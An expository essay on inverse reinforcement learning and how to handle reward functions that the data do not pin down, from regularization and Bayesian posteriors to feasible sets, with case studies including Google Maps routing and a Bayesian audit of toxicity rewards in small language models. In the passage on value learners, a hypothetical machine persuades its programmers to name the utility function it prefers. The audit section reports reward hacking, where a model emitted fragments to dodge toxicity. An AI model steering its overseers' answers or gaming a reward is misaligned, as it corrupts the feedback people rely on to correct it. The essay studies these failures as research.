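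Maximum entropy picks out one prediction of behaviour, but not always one reward. For the person who orders juice 73% of the time, any two weights that sum to 1 still fit. An algorithm that starts from (0, 0) raises both weights equally and ends at (0.5, 0.5), so the starting point acts as the regularizer here. An explicit penalty can also serve as the regularizer. Ziebart and colleagues cite a result that allowing for uncertainty in the observed feature totals is equivalent to adding a penalty on the absolute values of the weights, whose strength depends on the uncertainty.

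They tested the method on GPS records from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, covering more than 100,000 miles. They trained on a fifth of the usable trips and predicted the routes of the other 7,403 from their start and end points. On average, the maximum-entropy model's most likely route overlapped with the driver's for 78.8% of the distance, compared with 75.3% for maximum-margin planning and 72.4% for taking the fastest route. The model used only 22 weights, on features of roads and turns.

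Reward models for AI training follow the same pattern. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the standard method as fitting the Bradley-Terry formula by maximum likelihood, which pushes the score of the preferred answer above that of the rejected one. If people always prefer the same answer, the inferred gap between the scores is infinite. Adding a penalty of 0.01 times the squared gap reduces it to about 2.8, which means people would prefer that answer 94% of the time. In practice, developers penalize the network's weights instead of the gap, or stop training early. *RLBFF* (2025) reports training its Bradley-Terry model for one pass through the data because such models are known to overfit after that.

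### Why one answer may be enough

A planner needs one objective to rank its options, so someone who starts with a hundred candidate reward functions still has to combine them before a machine can act. Maximizing the average expected return across the hundred is equivalent to planning with their average as a single reward function, because expected return is linear in the rewards.

A good regularizer can also supply information missing from the data. Valentine and Sambridge describe compressed sensing, which relies on most real signals being sparse, meaning that only a few of the numbers in a suitable description differ from zero. With the right kind of random measurements, penalizing the sum of these numbers' absolute values recovers such a signal from far fewer observations than classical theory requires. If rewards are sparse in the same way, a penalty like Ng and Russell's could make the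 answer more accurate as well as unique. Human values may or may not have the structure that these penalties favour.

The strongest argument applies to imitation, where the true reward isn't needed at all. Abbeel and Ng prove this in one line. Write μ for the imitator's feature totals and μ_E for the expert's. For any weights w with a length of at most 1,

|w·μ − w·μ_E| ≤ |w|·|μ − μ_E| ≤ ε

The left side is the difference between the two returns. The imitator does at most ε worse than the expert, whatever the expert values, as long as the reward is a weighted sum of the features. If the reward is only approximately a weighted sum, the extra loss is at most proportional to the largest error in the approximation. Abbeel and Ng also give a formula for how many demonstrations are enough. With 10 features, a discount rate of 0.9 and a tolerance of a tenth of the largest possible return, the formula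 gives about 12,000 for 95% confidence. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* compares the learned reward to a classifier that tells the expert apart from the imitations so far, and stresses that the learned reward need not be what the expert wants.

If the environment stays the same, any member of the feasible set that makes the observed behaviour the only optimal one will reproduce that behaviour. People often leave out the requirement that it be the only optimal one, but a reward of zero everywhere is also in the feasible set for optimal behaviour, and a planner that maximizes it could do anything. This is a good reason to insist on a margin. With the Boltzmann rule or its close relatives, every member of the feasible set predicts exactly the observed behaviour, provided the imitator chooses by the same rule.

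### Route preferences in Google Maps

Finding one answer also takes less computation than finding several, which matters because most IRL algorithms have to solve a planning problem every time they adjust the reward. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) shows that the single-answer approach can scale. In August 2026, Rawat and Rust called it the largest published application of IRL to a real-world problem that they knew of.

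The researchers treated the world's road network as a decision problem with about 200 million states, one for each road segment. They took two weeks of anonymized trips made with navigation switched on and removed those with loops, poor GPS signals or unusual length. This left 110 million trips for training and 10 million for validation. The average drive was 9.7 kilometres long and crossed about 100 segments.

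The reward function had two parts. A small neural network scored each segment from features such as predicted travel time, surface and road type. A separate adjustable number for each segment was added to that score, with a penalty on absolute values to keep most of these numbers near zero. Together, the two parts had about 360 million parameters.

The algorithm assumes that a driver weighs all possible routes for the next H segments and then takes the best route for the rest of the trip. It reduces to maximum-margin planning when H = 0, to the Boltzmann rule when H = 1, and to maximum entropy when H is unlimited. H = 10 gave the best routes and trained 70% faster than maximum entropy. The final worldwide model took 1.4 GPU-years to train, spread over a large cluster, so training a hundred such models separately to form an ensemble would take 140 GPU-years.

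The researchers counted a predicted route as correct only if it matched the driver's route exactly. Their baseline was the fastest route, with hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. For driving worldwide, the share of exact matches rose from about 43% to nearly 50%, a relative improvement of 15.9%. For mopeds and other two-wheelers, which they tested in only nine metropolitan areas, it rose from about 45% to 56%, a relative improvement of 24.1%. These two improvements are the "16–24%" in the paper's summary. Partial overlap with the driver's route improved less, from 69% to 72% for driving worldwide.

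Most of the gain over the baseline came from the flexible reward. For driving in the nine test areas, the baseline matched 42.7% of routes. The new algorithm matched 45.5% with a simple linear reward and 50.3% with the neural network and per-segment numbers added. With the same flexible reward, the Boltzmann rule and maximum entropy came within half a percentage point of the new algorithm, while maximum margin matched only 46.8%.

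The per-segment numbers are hard to read as preferences, though. In Nottingham, the map marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed. Drivers used the road anyway, so the model learned a large positive correction for it. In Spokane, the model learned a large negative correction for a stretch that the map wrongly listed as drivable. These corrections improve the directions, but they compensate for mistakes in the map and don't measure what drivers want. The paper acknowledges that the model will learn some rewards that don't reflect users' true preferences. Because the drivers had navigation switched on, some of their choices probably also reflect the app's earlier suggestions.

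None of this hurts the application, because the model has to find routes on the same roads for new pairs of start and end points, which is what the validation trips test. The approach transfers less well to new places. Models trained in one region did worse in others, which the researchers attribute to local preferences, and a number learned for a particular gate in Nottingham can't be used in Cairo. The study strongly supports the claim that one regularized reward can predict behaviour at scale, but it is only weak evidence that the reward recovers values.

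### The charge of arbitrariness

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, argue that most reward learning methods draw an arbitrary reward from the feasible set and treat it as the true one. They object that there is no reason to expect the resulting choice to do well under the true reward, and that the methods don't estimate how badly it might do, so nobody can tell whether it is safe to use. They prefer to choose whatever does best in the worst case over the feasible set.

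Defenders can answer that a regularized choice, unlike a random draw, rests on a penalty that anyone can inspect and replace with a better one. One could also choose the middle of the feasible set. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) derives formulas for the set's centroid, a kind of average of all its members. This makes the choice more principled, but someone still has to decide how much weight each member gets in the average.

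Lazzati and Metelli's complaint that a single answer comes with no estimate of loss is weaker for imitation. Abbeel and Ng's bound limits the loss under every reward that their assumptions allow, including the worst one, and Lazzati and Metelli note that many imitation algorithms can be seen as using the pair's worst-case approach. When the task stays the same, researchers can also measure performance directly on held-back data, as Google did with 10 million validation trips.

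Neither reply covers a change of environment. If wine no longer causes a hangover, for example, only d matters. An observer who has settled on (0.5, 0.5) for the person who orders juice 73% of the time would then conclude that juice is better by 0.5. But the true weights could just as well be (−1, 2), which make wine better by 1, or (−10, 11), which make it better by 10. The observer can't detect this danger by testing the regularized reward on held-back data from the old environment.

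Reward models have this problem too. Lazzati and Metelli classify reward design, where engineers train a new system on a learned reward, as planning rather than imitation. Developers want the trained system to find answers that score higher than the ones people compared. There is no expert whose feature totals it could match, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee doesn't apply.

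## The case for a probability distribution over rewards

If an observer settles on weights of (0.5, 0.5) for the person who orders juice 73% of the time, the observer discards every other pair of weights that sums to 1. In *Inverse problems = Quest for information*, Tarantola and Valette (1981) proposed keeping every candidate by making the answer to an inverse problem a probability distribution over all the possible causes. This distribution is unique even when many causes fit the data.

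The distribution combines a prior, the probabilities before anyone looks at the data, with a likelihood L(m), which measures how well the predictions of a candidate m match the data. The result is the posterior:

posterior(m) = k · prior(m) · L(m)

The constant k makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the observer starts with independent normal distributions, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, for the juice drinker's two weights, d for the juice itself and e for each later step. After the observer learns that d + e = 1, the posterior mean is (0.5, 0.5), the same pair that regularization gave. But the posterior also gives d a standard deviation of 0.71. If wine stops causing hangovers, so that only d matters, the observer will still bet on juice but will put the chance that wine is better at 24%.

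That 24% depends heavily on the prior. With a prior standard deviation of 10, the mean is still (0.5, 0.5), but the chance that wine is better rises to 47%.

### Sampling models of the Earth

One can plot the posterior for a problem with two unknowns. Models of the Earth can have millions of unknowns, so geophysicists explore the possible models at random with Monte Carlo methods, which they first used for this in the late 1960s. Mosegaard and Tarantola (2000) think the more elegant Backus-Gilbert theory dominated at first only because computers were so limited (*Probabilistic Approach to Inverse Problems*).

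The most versatile of these methods uses the Metropolis rule to take a random walk through the candidates. At each step, the computer proposes a small change to the current candidate. If the changed candidate is more probable, the walk moves there. If it is a third as probable, the walk moves there one time in three and otherwise stays put. In the long run, the walk spends time in each region in proportion to that region's probability. The rule uses only ratios of probabilities, so nobody has to calculate k.

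Mosegaard and Tarantola recommend watching the samples as a film. A first film, made without the data, shows the assumptions in the prior. A second, made with the data, typically shows many different models of the Earth that all predict the measurements within their errors. The data resolve well the features that persist from frame to frame. The fraction of frames that show one feature without another estimates the probability that the Earth has the first but lacks the second.

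The single most probable model can be a poor guide to the distribution as a whole. Mosegaard and Tarantola give the example of a random curve that wiggles around zero. The most probable curve is a flat line, yet practically every curve drawn from the distribution wiggles. The same concern applies to Tikhonov regularization, which reports the most probable model under the posterior when the problem is linear and the prior and errors are normally distributed.

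A distribution can also account for doubts about the forward model, the theory that links causes to data. Tarantola and Valette treat this theory as uncertain too, and when the errors in the theory and in the measurements both follow normal distributions, their variances add. The same approach could cover some doubts about how a person's values lead to choices, if someone can quantify those doubts.

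The prior is harder to settle, and treating all possibilities as equally likely doesn't make it neutral. Suppose a prospector knows only that a buried sphere has a radius between 0 and 100 metres. The chance that the radius is less than 50 metres is 50% if every radius is equally likely, but 12.5% if every volume is. Mosegaard and Tarantola therefore require the analyst to define which distribution counts as uninformative for each quantity.

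### Machines that start out uncertain

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, proposed a similar approach to a machine's goals. As LessWrong's entry on value learning recounts, the designers give the machine a pool of utility functions (rules that score possible outcomes) instead of just one, along with a way to assign each a probability in light of experience. In *Value loading*, Dewey has the machine choose the action a that maximizes

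Σ P(w | e, a) · Σ u(w) · P(C(u) | w)

The first sum runs over the possible worlds w, given the evidence e and the action. The second runs over the utility functions u in the pool, and P(C(u) | w) is the probability that u is the correct one if w is the actual world. For example, if a machine trusts its programmers completely, this probability depends on what the programmers have said in w.

This creates a loophole, because the machine's actions can influence what the programmers say. *Value learners & wireheading* explains that the machine scores each possible future using the distribution over utility functions that would hold in that future. Suppose it can serve either tea or cake. One utility function gives 1 for tea and 0 for cake, and the other gives 10 for cake and 0 for tea. If the machine asks which is right and both answers are equally likely, its expected utility is 0.5·1 + 0.5·10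 = 5.5. If it can persuade the programmers to say "cake", its expected utility is 10, so it would choose persuading them over asking. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, warns that machines which learn their values may try to steer the learning in this way.

The loophole closes if the correct utility function is a fact that the machine can't change, and the machine correctly models how its behaviour affects people's answers. It then learns nothing from an answer it has coaxed out of someone. It would still have to guess, and serving cake would have an expected utility of 0.5·10 = 5, less than the 5.5 it expects from asking an honest question. Bayesian IRL treats the reward function as this kind of fixed fact.

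The example also assumes that 1 point under the first utility function is worth as much as 1 point under the second. When β is unknown, a person's choices can't show this, because they don't determine the scale of the rewards.

Stuart Russell made uncertainty about human preferences a general principle of AI design in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues summarize his three principles in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026): a machine's only objective is to realize human preferences, it is initially uncertain what they are, and human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them. The initial uncertainty is essential because no evidence can change a probability of 0 or 1, so a machine that starts out certain of a reward function will stay certain no matter how much people object.

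### Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Ramachandran and Amir put a prior on reward functions and use the Boltzmann rule as the likelihood. They assume the person is trying to maximize reward and follows the same policy throughout, so the probabilities of separate choices multiply.

Suppose someone takes the stairs instead of the lift three times. An observer considers three hypotheses about the value of the stairs minus the value of the lift, gives each a prior probability of one third, and assumes β = 1.

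| Hypothesis | Stairs minus lift | Chance of stairs on one trip | Chance of stairs on all three | Posterior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Enjoys the exercise | 2 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.15 |
| Mildly prefers the lift | −1 | 0.27 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Because the priors are equal, the posterior is the fourth column divided by its total. The observer can also predict the next trip by averaging the chances in the third column, weighted by the posterior. This gives an 81% chance of the stairs.

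A fourth hypothesis is that the person doesn't care about exercise but is afraid of lifts, which also puts the stairs ahead by 2. With equal priors, enjoyment and fear each end up with a probability of 0.45, indifference with 0.08 and a preference for the lift with 0.01. If the person takes the stairs 30 times in a row, enjoyment and fear each approach 0.5, and they are still tied after 3,000 trips. More of this data can't separate them because both predict the same choices, so their relative probability depends only on the prior. If the observer initially thought fear was a tenth as likely as enjoyment, it stays a tenth as likely. The difference matters to an employer who wants to move the person's office to the twentieth floor.

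The probabilities also depend on which hypotheses the observer considers. The total probability that the stairs are ahead by 2 rose from 0.83 to 0.90 only because the observer thought of a second reason for it and gave that reason an equal share of the prior.

Mosegaard and Tarantola accept this dependence on the prior because "data alone cannot have a preferred model". A regularizer also has to select among explanations that fit the data equally well.

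Ramachandran and Amir suggest several priors. Someone with no expectations about the rewards can treat all values within a range as equally likely. If most states probably matter little, a normal or Laplace distribution around zero is more suitable (the Laplace has a sharper peak and heavier tails), though choosing either also makes a claim about what people value. For tasks with a few goals, they suggest a distribution with peaks at the low and high ends. In a test on simulated adventure games, where an agent hunts for treasure in a dungeon, they used a prior that links the rewards of similar situations. For example, once the agent has the treasure, two situations that differ only in whether a door is locked should have similar rewards. They recovered the rewards more accurately with this prior than with a uniform or normal one.

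Ramachandran and Amir also prove that regularization can be a special case of their method. If the person's policy is optimal and fully known, Ng and Russell's original algorithm returns the peak of the posterior for a Laplace prior. They prefer the posterior mean, because the posterior typically has several peaks and the highest may not be representative. The mean also minimizes the expected squared error. In the first version of the stairs example, the most probable value is 2 and the mean is 1.63.

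In experiments on random decision problems with 10 to 1,000 states, their method recovered rewards more accurately than Ng and Russell's and produced better policies. One simulated expert had not finished learning, and the other planned only a limited number of steps ahead. Neither followed the Boltzmann rule exactly, so the method worked despite at least these departures from its assumptions.

A planner that maximizes average return needs only the posterior mean of the reward, just as it needs only the average of a hundred separate candidates. Ramachandran and Amir prove that planning with the mean reward also minimizes the expected loss relative to the best policy. The spread of the posterior therefore doesn't change what a risk-neutral machine does if it can't learn anything more. The spread matters if the machine can ask questions, or if people want to know how far to trust its conclusions.

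### The cost of planning for every candidate

A sampler needs the Q values of every candidate reward function it tries, so it may have to solve thousands of planning problems. Ramachandran and Amir's algorithm, PolicyWalk, saves some of the work:

1. Start from a random reward function and compute its optimal policy.
2. Propose a neighbouring reward function, in which the rewards are slightly different.
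3. Check whether the current policy is still optimal. If not, update it, which usually takes only a few steps because the new policy is similar to the old one.
4. Move to the proposed reward function or stay put, according to the Metropolis rule, and go back to step 2.

Bayesian IRL is still too slow for large problems. According to Bajgar and colleagues, it was generally limited to finite problems or ones with only a few dimensions, while other researchers were using single-answer IRL for Google Maps and for cars in heavy traffic.

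Their own method, Q-based Variational IRL (QVIRL), appeared in August 2026 and avoids repeated planning by working with Q values from the start. Getting from rewards to optimal Q values requires planning, but the reverse takes one subtraction:

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ · E[max Q(s′, b)]

The maximum is over the actions b available in the next state s′, and E averages over the possible next states. If an action is worth 5, the best action in the next state is worth 4 and γ = 0.9, the reward is 5 − 0.9 × 4 = 1.4. Each set of optimal Q values corresponds to exactly one expected reward function, so a distribution over Q values implies a distribution over rewards.

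QVIRL uses variational inference, which looks for the closest match to the posterior within a family of simpler distributions, in this case joint normal distributions over Q values, instead of sampling the posterior. A neural network gives the mean and standard deviation for each action in each state and determines how strongly the Q values are correlated. Training makes the observed actions more probable, with a penalty for moving the implied rewards away from the prior. The maximum of several normally distributed values isn't normally distributed, so QVIRL approximates it by taking the actions two at a time, a method that dates from 1961.

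The correlations matter because choices reveal only the differences between actions' Q values. Adding 10 to the Q value of every action in a state does not change the choices an observer sees. The individual values can therefore be very uncertain even when the differences between them are well known.

Bajgar and colleagues first tested how well QVIRL approximates the true posterior, using 100 random grids of 64 squares. They gave it five demonstrations of five steps each in every grid. They compared it with ValueWalk, an accurate but slow sampling method, and AVRIL, an earlier variational method that keeps only a single estimate of the Q values. In the table, a return of 0 matches acting at random and 100 is optimal.

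| Method | True rewards inside the 90% interval | Return when planning with the mean reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ValueWalk | 88.8% | 75.4 |
| QVIRL | 90.1% | 70.8 |
| AVRIL | 52.1% | −22.2 |

QVIRL's 90% intervals are almost perfectly calibrated, while AVRIL's are badly overconfident. But the test favoured any method that computes the posterior correctly. The researchers drew the true rewards from essentially the distribution they used as the prior, and the simulated expert followed the Boltzmann rule with the β that QVIRL assumed. The results show that QVIRL comes close to the right posterior when the prior and human model are known, but not that its intervals would be calibrated for real people.

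The researchers also tried a cautious version that maximizes the average return in the worst 10% of cases. This barely improved that average under ValueWalk's posterior, from 49.0 to 49.7, and lowered the true return to 66.9.

In two larger simulations, landing a spacecraft and driving on a motorway, QVIRL reached roughly expert performance from fewer demonstrations than other methods, which caught up after 15 demonstrations of landing and 3 of driving. It was the first Bayesian IRL method to learn from raw pixels. Given 20 demonstrations per Atari game, it scored 19.7 in Pong and 701 in Space Invaders. IQ-Learn, a strong imitation method that produces a single estimate, scored 20.0 and 740. QVIRL assigned a much higher likelihood than IQ-Learn to the expert's moves in games not used in training, but keeping a distribution didn't improve its scores.

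QVIRL requires a value for β, the expert's reliability. When the researchers deliberately gave it wrong values, slightly underestimating β generally did less harm than overestimating it. With a single demonstration, an underestimate worked better than the true value. Other mistakes in the model of the human may be harder to guard against.

### Auditing the objectives of language models

The inverse problem also arises when someone wants to infer a trained AI model's objective. Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, applied Bayesian IRL to six small language models: three Pythia models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters, two SmolLM models with 135 million and 360 million, and Llama-3.2-1B. They used reinforcement learning to make a less toxic "expert" version of each, with a toxicity classifier as the reward, so they knew the true reward and could check whether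 their method recovered it.

The evidence was pairs of completions, each about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) long, that the original model and the expert produced from the same prompts. The prompts came from a collection of about 99,000. The researchers treated each pair as a comparison that the expert's completion won, and used the Bradley-Terry formula as the likelihood. The reward was a weighted sum of features from the language model's own representation of the text, and each weight had a normal prior centred on zero.

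They split the pairs into five equal rounds and used the posterior from each round as the prior for the next. Like Bajgar and colleagues, they approximated the posterior with a normal distribution, but in theirs all the weights were independent.

For the Llama model, the predicted probabilities closely matched the observed frequencies, both for picking the less toxic completion of a pair and for judging single texts. Accuracy rose and calibration error fell over the five rounds. Larger models generally gave more accurate and better-calibrated results. Some of the small ones were calibrated, but their probabilities did little to separate the expert's completions from the original model's.

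The posterior also narrowed in every round. With this likelihood and this approximation, the best-fitting variance of each weight can only fall as comparisons are added, even if the comparisons contradict each other. Yet Bou and colleagues take the narrowing as direct evidence that the ambiguity is shrinking, and would take any widening as a sign of conflicting data.

The narrowing can also hide ambiguity. Suppose two features always occur together, as enjoyment of exercise and fear of lifts did in the stairs example, so the data determine only the sum of their weights. If each weight has a prior standard deviation of 1, its true posterior standard deviation never falls below about 0.71. But an approximation that treats the weights as independent can bring both standard deviations close to zero, wrongly implying near certainty about each weight. QVIRL models correlations, so it can represent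 this kind of ambiguity.

Bou and colleagues also found that the inferred reward was more uncertain for texts further from the training data, with a correlation of 0.989 between its variance and that distance. High variance could be a useful warning that a text is unfamiliar, though much of the correlation follows from the formula, since the variance of a weighted sum grows as the features move away from their average values.

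In the last stage, the researchers trained the original model on the inferred reward. The original models had produced toxic text 12–26% of the time on a set of high-risk prompts, and training on the true reward had brought most of them down to 2% or less. Training on the inferred reward from any of rounds two to five reduced toxicity by about as much. The reward from round one led to reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what its designers want. The Llama model avoided toxic words by producing fragments like "Edit. And".

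This stage used only the posterior mean, which is again one answer. Round one used only a fifth of the data, so its failure shows that more data helped. A single regularized reward might have improved just as much with the same data. The distribution could have provided a warning before training began, because the uncertainty was highest after round one.

### Choosing the next question

A machine that can ask questions has a better reason to keep the whole distribution, because it can use the distribution to work out which question would teach it the most. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, choose the question with the highest information gain:

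gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer | θ)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. For a question with two possible answers, entropy is 1 if both are equally likely and 0 if one is certain. The first term is the machine's overall uncertainty about the answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain given the reward function θ, averaged over the posterior. The gain is high when each candidate reward function strongly predicts one answer, but different candidates predict different answers.

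Suppose the observer has watched the stairs for so long that only two explanations are left, enjoyment and fear, each with a probability of 50%. The observer can offer the person one of three choices.

| Choice | Prediction if the person enjoys exercise | Prediction if the person fears lifts | Gain in bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stairs or lift | 88% stairs | 88% stairs | 0 |
| Blue lift or green lift | 50% blue | 50% blue | 0 |
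| Escalator or lift | 50% escalator | 88% escalator | 0.13 |

The answer to the second question is the hardest to predict, but it wouldn't help the observer infer the person's motives. For the third question, the observer expects the person to choose the escalator with a probability of 69%, so the answer has an entropy of 0.89 bits. If the observer knew the motive, the entropy would be 1 bit for enjoyment and 0.53 bits for fear, an average of 0.76. The answer is therefore expected to provide 0.13 bits of information about the motive. One answer isn't decisive, but if the person chooses the escalator three times in a row, the probability of fear rises to 85%.

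When the reward function is a neural network, maintaining a posterior over its thousands of weights is hard. Zhou and Biyik restrict the posterior to 200 directions in which the weights can vary, and update it with an extended Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a hidden quantity from noisy readings. The filter processes each answer only once. To estimate the gain from asking a question, the method draws 100 reward functions from the posterior and compares their predictions.

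They tested it on 12 simulated tasks, including walking, twirling a pen with a robotic hand and getting through a maze. Each task allowed 60 questions, which a computer answered using the true reward and the Bradley-Terry formula. The method predicted preferences at least as well as four alternatives. It was about 5 times faster than training an ensemble of five networks and more than 40 times faster than the slowest alternative. Of the three rules tested for choosing questions, only information gain did at least as well as random choice with all five methods. One of the other rules picked the questions with the least predictable answers, and the other picked those with the most disagreement between the candidates.

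Better questions did not lead to better behaviour, however. When Zhou and Biyik trained policies on the average of the sampled reward functions, all the methods performed similarly, and either matched or did slightly worse than training on the true reward. In these tests, the better posterior mainly reduced the number of questions and the computing time needed. None of the methods predicted preferences well when the answers came from a crowd of real people. Zhou and Biyik attribute this to differences between the people, which a distribution with a single peak can't represent.

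A machine can also use QVIRL's posterior to choose what to ask an expert. It picks a starting point, and the expert demonstrates what to do from there. On the random grids, with up to 30 requests, QVIRL learned almost as well as ValueWalk, while AVRIL stopped improving after about 10. In the spacecraft simulation, Bajgar and colleagues compared two rules for choosing the starting point. One was designed to gain the most information about the reward, and the other to reduce the risk of high regret (how much worse a policy does than the best one). Both did much better than random choice. The two rules can favour different starting points, because some facts about a person make no difference to what the machine should do. For example, a machine that only has to hold the stairwell door open doesn't need to know whether the person is afraid of lifts.

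## The case for the whole set of candidates, without probabilities

When two explanations predict the same behaviour, as enjoyment of exercise and fear of lifts did for the person on the stairs, their relative probability comes entirely from the prior.

Some researchers would therefore report every explanation that fits and leave out the probabilities. Readers who think one explanation is more likely than another can add their own prior. This is harder with a posterior, because readers first have to remove the analyst's prior, and they can't recover any explanation that the analyst gave zero probability.

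### Sets in geophysics, hydrology and economics

George Backus, one of the two geophysicists behind Backus-Gilbert theory, distinguished two kinds of prior information in *Comparing hard and soft prior bounds in geophysical inverse problems* (1988). A soft bound is a probability distribution describing the observer's opinion about the unknown. A hard bound is an inequality that the unknown must satisfy. For example, by itself the measurement m1 + 2·m2 = 2 puts no limit on m1. If the analyst also knows that m1² + m2² is at most 1, then m1 must lie between 0 and 0.8. According to the paper, some prior information like this is essential unless the quantity of interest is a linear combination of the measurements, as 3·m1 + 6·m2 is here.

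In 1970 Backus suggested that analysts could replace a hard bound with a suitable soft one. He later concluded that he was wrong, because with infinitely many unknowns the replacement always adds information that nobody has. The effect is already strong with 100 unknowns, as many as in a reward function for 25 states and 4 actions. Suppose the analyst knows only that the squares of the unknowns add up to at most 1. The seemingly neutral assumption that every combination within this limit is equally likely makes the chance of the sum of squares being below 0.81 less than one in 30,000. It also makes it nearly certain that no unknown exceeds 0.5, although the bound allows any of them to be as large as 1.

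A hard bound can be quite informative if it comes from physics. Backus (1988), in *Confidence Set Inference*, studied the magnetic field at the boundary between the Earth's core and mantle. The electric currents that produce this field also produce heat, which can't exceed the heat flowing out of the Earth. With this bound, measurements from above the surface resolve features of the field as small as about 25 degrees across, or 19 degrees under the most favourable treatment of magnetism in the crust.

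Geophysicists also use such limits to check their data. Parker and Booker (1996) work with surveys that infer the ground's electrical resistance from natural electric and magnetic signals. They calculate the highest and lowest values that the other measurements permit at any given frequency. These limits can fill in for missing readings, and the method exposed faulty equipment or processing in some of their examples.

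Hydrologists have a similar problem when they predict a river's flow from rainfall. Very different settings of a model often reproduce the recorded flow about equally well, which Keith Beven calls equifinality. In the method he and Andrew Binley published in 1992, the modeller tries thousands of random settings and keeps every one that fits better than a chosen threshold. The forecast is the range of flows these settings predict. The usual version gives more weight to settings that fit better, so it is not entirely free of probabilities, but it does not discard a setting just because another fits slightly better.

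In economics, Charles Manski made it respectable to report the whole set of candidates, under the name of partial identification. Suppose a survey asks 1,000 people whether they want to work from home, 800 of them answer, and 480 say yes. If the other 200 would have answered in the same proportions, 60% of the whole group want to. Without that assumption, the share could be anything from 48% to 68%. Manski would report this range first and then show how each further assumption narrows it, because stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible.

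### Estimating the set from observations

Metelli and three colleagues brought this approach to inverse reinforcement learning in 2021 by proposing to estimate the whole feasible set of reward functions instead of choosing one. Computing the set requires the person's policy and the transition probabilities, and in practice an observer has to estimate both. Actions alone can mislead an observer about what a person wants. In an example from Lindner and colleagues, a person might want a treasure more than a carrot but still recommend the path to the carrot because the treasure is very hard to reach.

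An estimated set can omit reward functions that belong in it or include ones that don't, so Lindner and colleagues require two things of it. Every reward function in the true set must have a counterpart in the estimate that leads to nearly the same results, which they compare to recall. Every reward function in the estimate must also have such a counterpart in the true set, which they compare to precision. Without the second requirement, an observer could satisfy the first by reporting every possible reward function.

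They also prove how errors in the observations carry over to the rewards. For each r in the true set, the estimated set contains an r̂ with

|r(s, a) − r̂(s, a)| ≤ A · |π(a | s) − π̂(a | s)| + Σ V(s′) · |P(s′ | s, a) − P̂(s′ | s, a)|

The hats mark estimates. The first term comes from mistakes about what the person does, and the second from mistakes about where actions lead. A and V are at most the largest possible reward multiplied by the number of steps left, so the same mistake can do more damage early in a long task. If the observer can sample any state and action at will, then, ignoring logarithmic terms, the number of samples needed is at most proportional to the number of states times the number of actions times the fifth power of the number of steps, and it quadruples when the allowed error is halved.

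This assumes the observer can keep exploring and asking questions. Often the observer has only recordings, which may never show where the rejected actions lead. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, prove that in this case even infinitely many recordings may not determine the feasible set. They propose reporting two sets instead. The inner set contains the reward functions that fit the recordings wherever the unseen actions might lead, and the outer set contains those that fit for at least one possible outcome of those actions.

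In the earlier example of the person who always orders juice, d is the immediate advantage of juice over wine, and e is the advantage per step of state B, which follows juice, over state C, the hangover. Suppose the observer has never seen anyone order wine and doesn't know whether it leads to B or C. If wine leads to C, a reward function fits when d + e is not negative. If it leads to B, a reward function fits when d is not negative.

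| d | e | Fits if wine leads to C | Fits if wine leads to B | Conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | yes | yes | certainly fits |
| −1 | 2 | yes | no | undecided |
| −1 | 0 | no | no | ruled out |

With a limited number of recordings, the observer is also unsure about the effects of the actions that do appear in them. The paper's main algorithm, PIRLO, allows for this by considering every set of transition probabilities reasonably close to the observed frequencies. It shrinks the inner set and enlarges the outer one until, with high probability, the true feasible set lies between them. Lazzati and colleagues suggest using the result to check reward functions from other methods, and they try this on highway driving data.

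The inner set has a serious limitation, which they call a "bitter lesson". If the observer has only recordings of a person who always acts the same way in the same situation, every reward function in the inner set gives the person's action at least as much immediate reward as any alternative. In the example, d can't be negative, so the inner set excludes the reward function of a wine lover who orders juice to avoid a hangover. It also excludes the reward function of anyone else who gives up immediate reward for a later benefit. The remedy is to learn where the rejected actions lead. Once the observer knows that wine leads to C, the second row of the table changes from undecided to certain.

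### A score in place of membership

The feasible set can also be hard to estimate in large problems. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, prove that an observer may need at least one observation of the person in every state to estimate it, even if a few known features determine the rewards. Their proof uses an example like this one. A driver faces a million equally common situations and can either stay in lane or change lanes in each. Changing lanes is worth 0, and staying is worth the same number, θ, in every situation. If the driver always stays, θ can be anything from 0 to 1. If the driver changes lanes in just one situation, both actions must be equally good, so θ has to be 0. An observer who has missed a single situation can't tell which of these two very different sets is correct.

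The abrupt change comes from assuming that the driver never makes a mistake. Lazzati and colleagues prove the same lower limit for drivers who may fall short of the best result by some amount, but in that setting the limit matters less in practice. If the allowed shortfall is 0.1, their formulas give a range for θ from −0.1 to 1 in the first case and from −0.1000001 to 1 in the second. Few observers would have reason to collect a million observations to tell these ranges apart.

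One proposed solution is to score each reward function instead of only checking whether it belongs to the feasible set. The score is the best expected return anyone could get under that reward function, minus the expected return of what the person actually does. Members of the feasible set score zero. Suppose someone chooses a muffin over cake and soup. The feasible set excludes a reward of 0.99 for the muffin, 1 for cake and 0 for soup. It also excludes a reward of 0 for the muffin, 1 for cake and 0 for soup. The first scores only 0.01 because it makes the muffin almost as good as the cake, while the second scores 1.

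The score is also easier to estimate, because the observer needs the average return of the recorded behaviour and an estimate of the best possible return, but not the person's action in every state. If a few features describe both the rewards and the transitions, the number of observations needed depends on the number of features, not the number of states.

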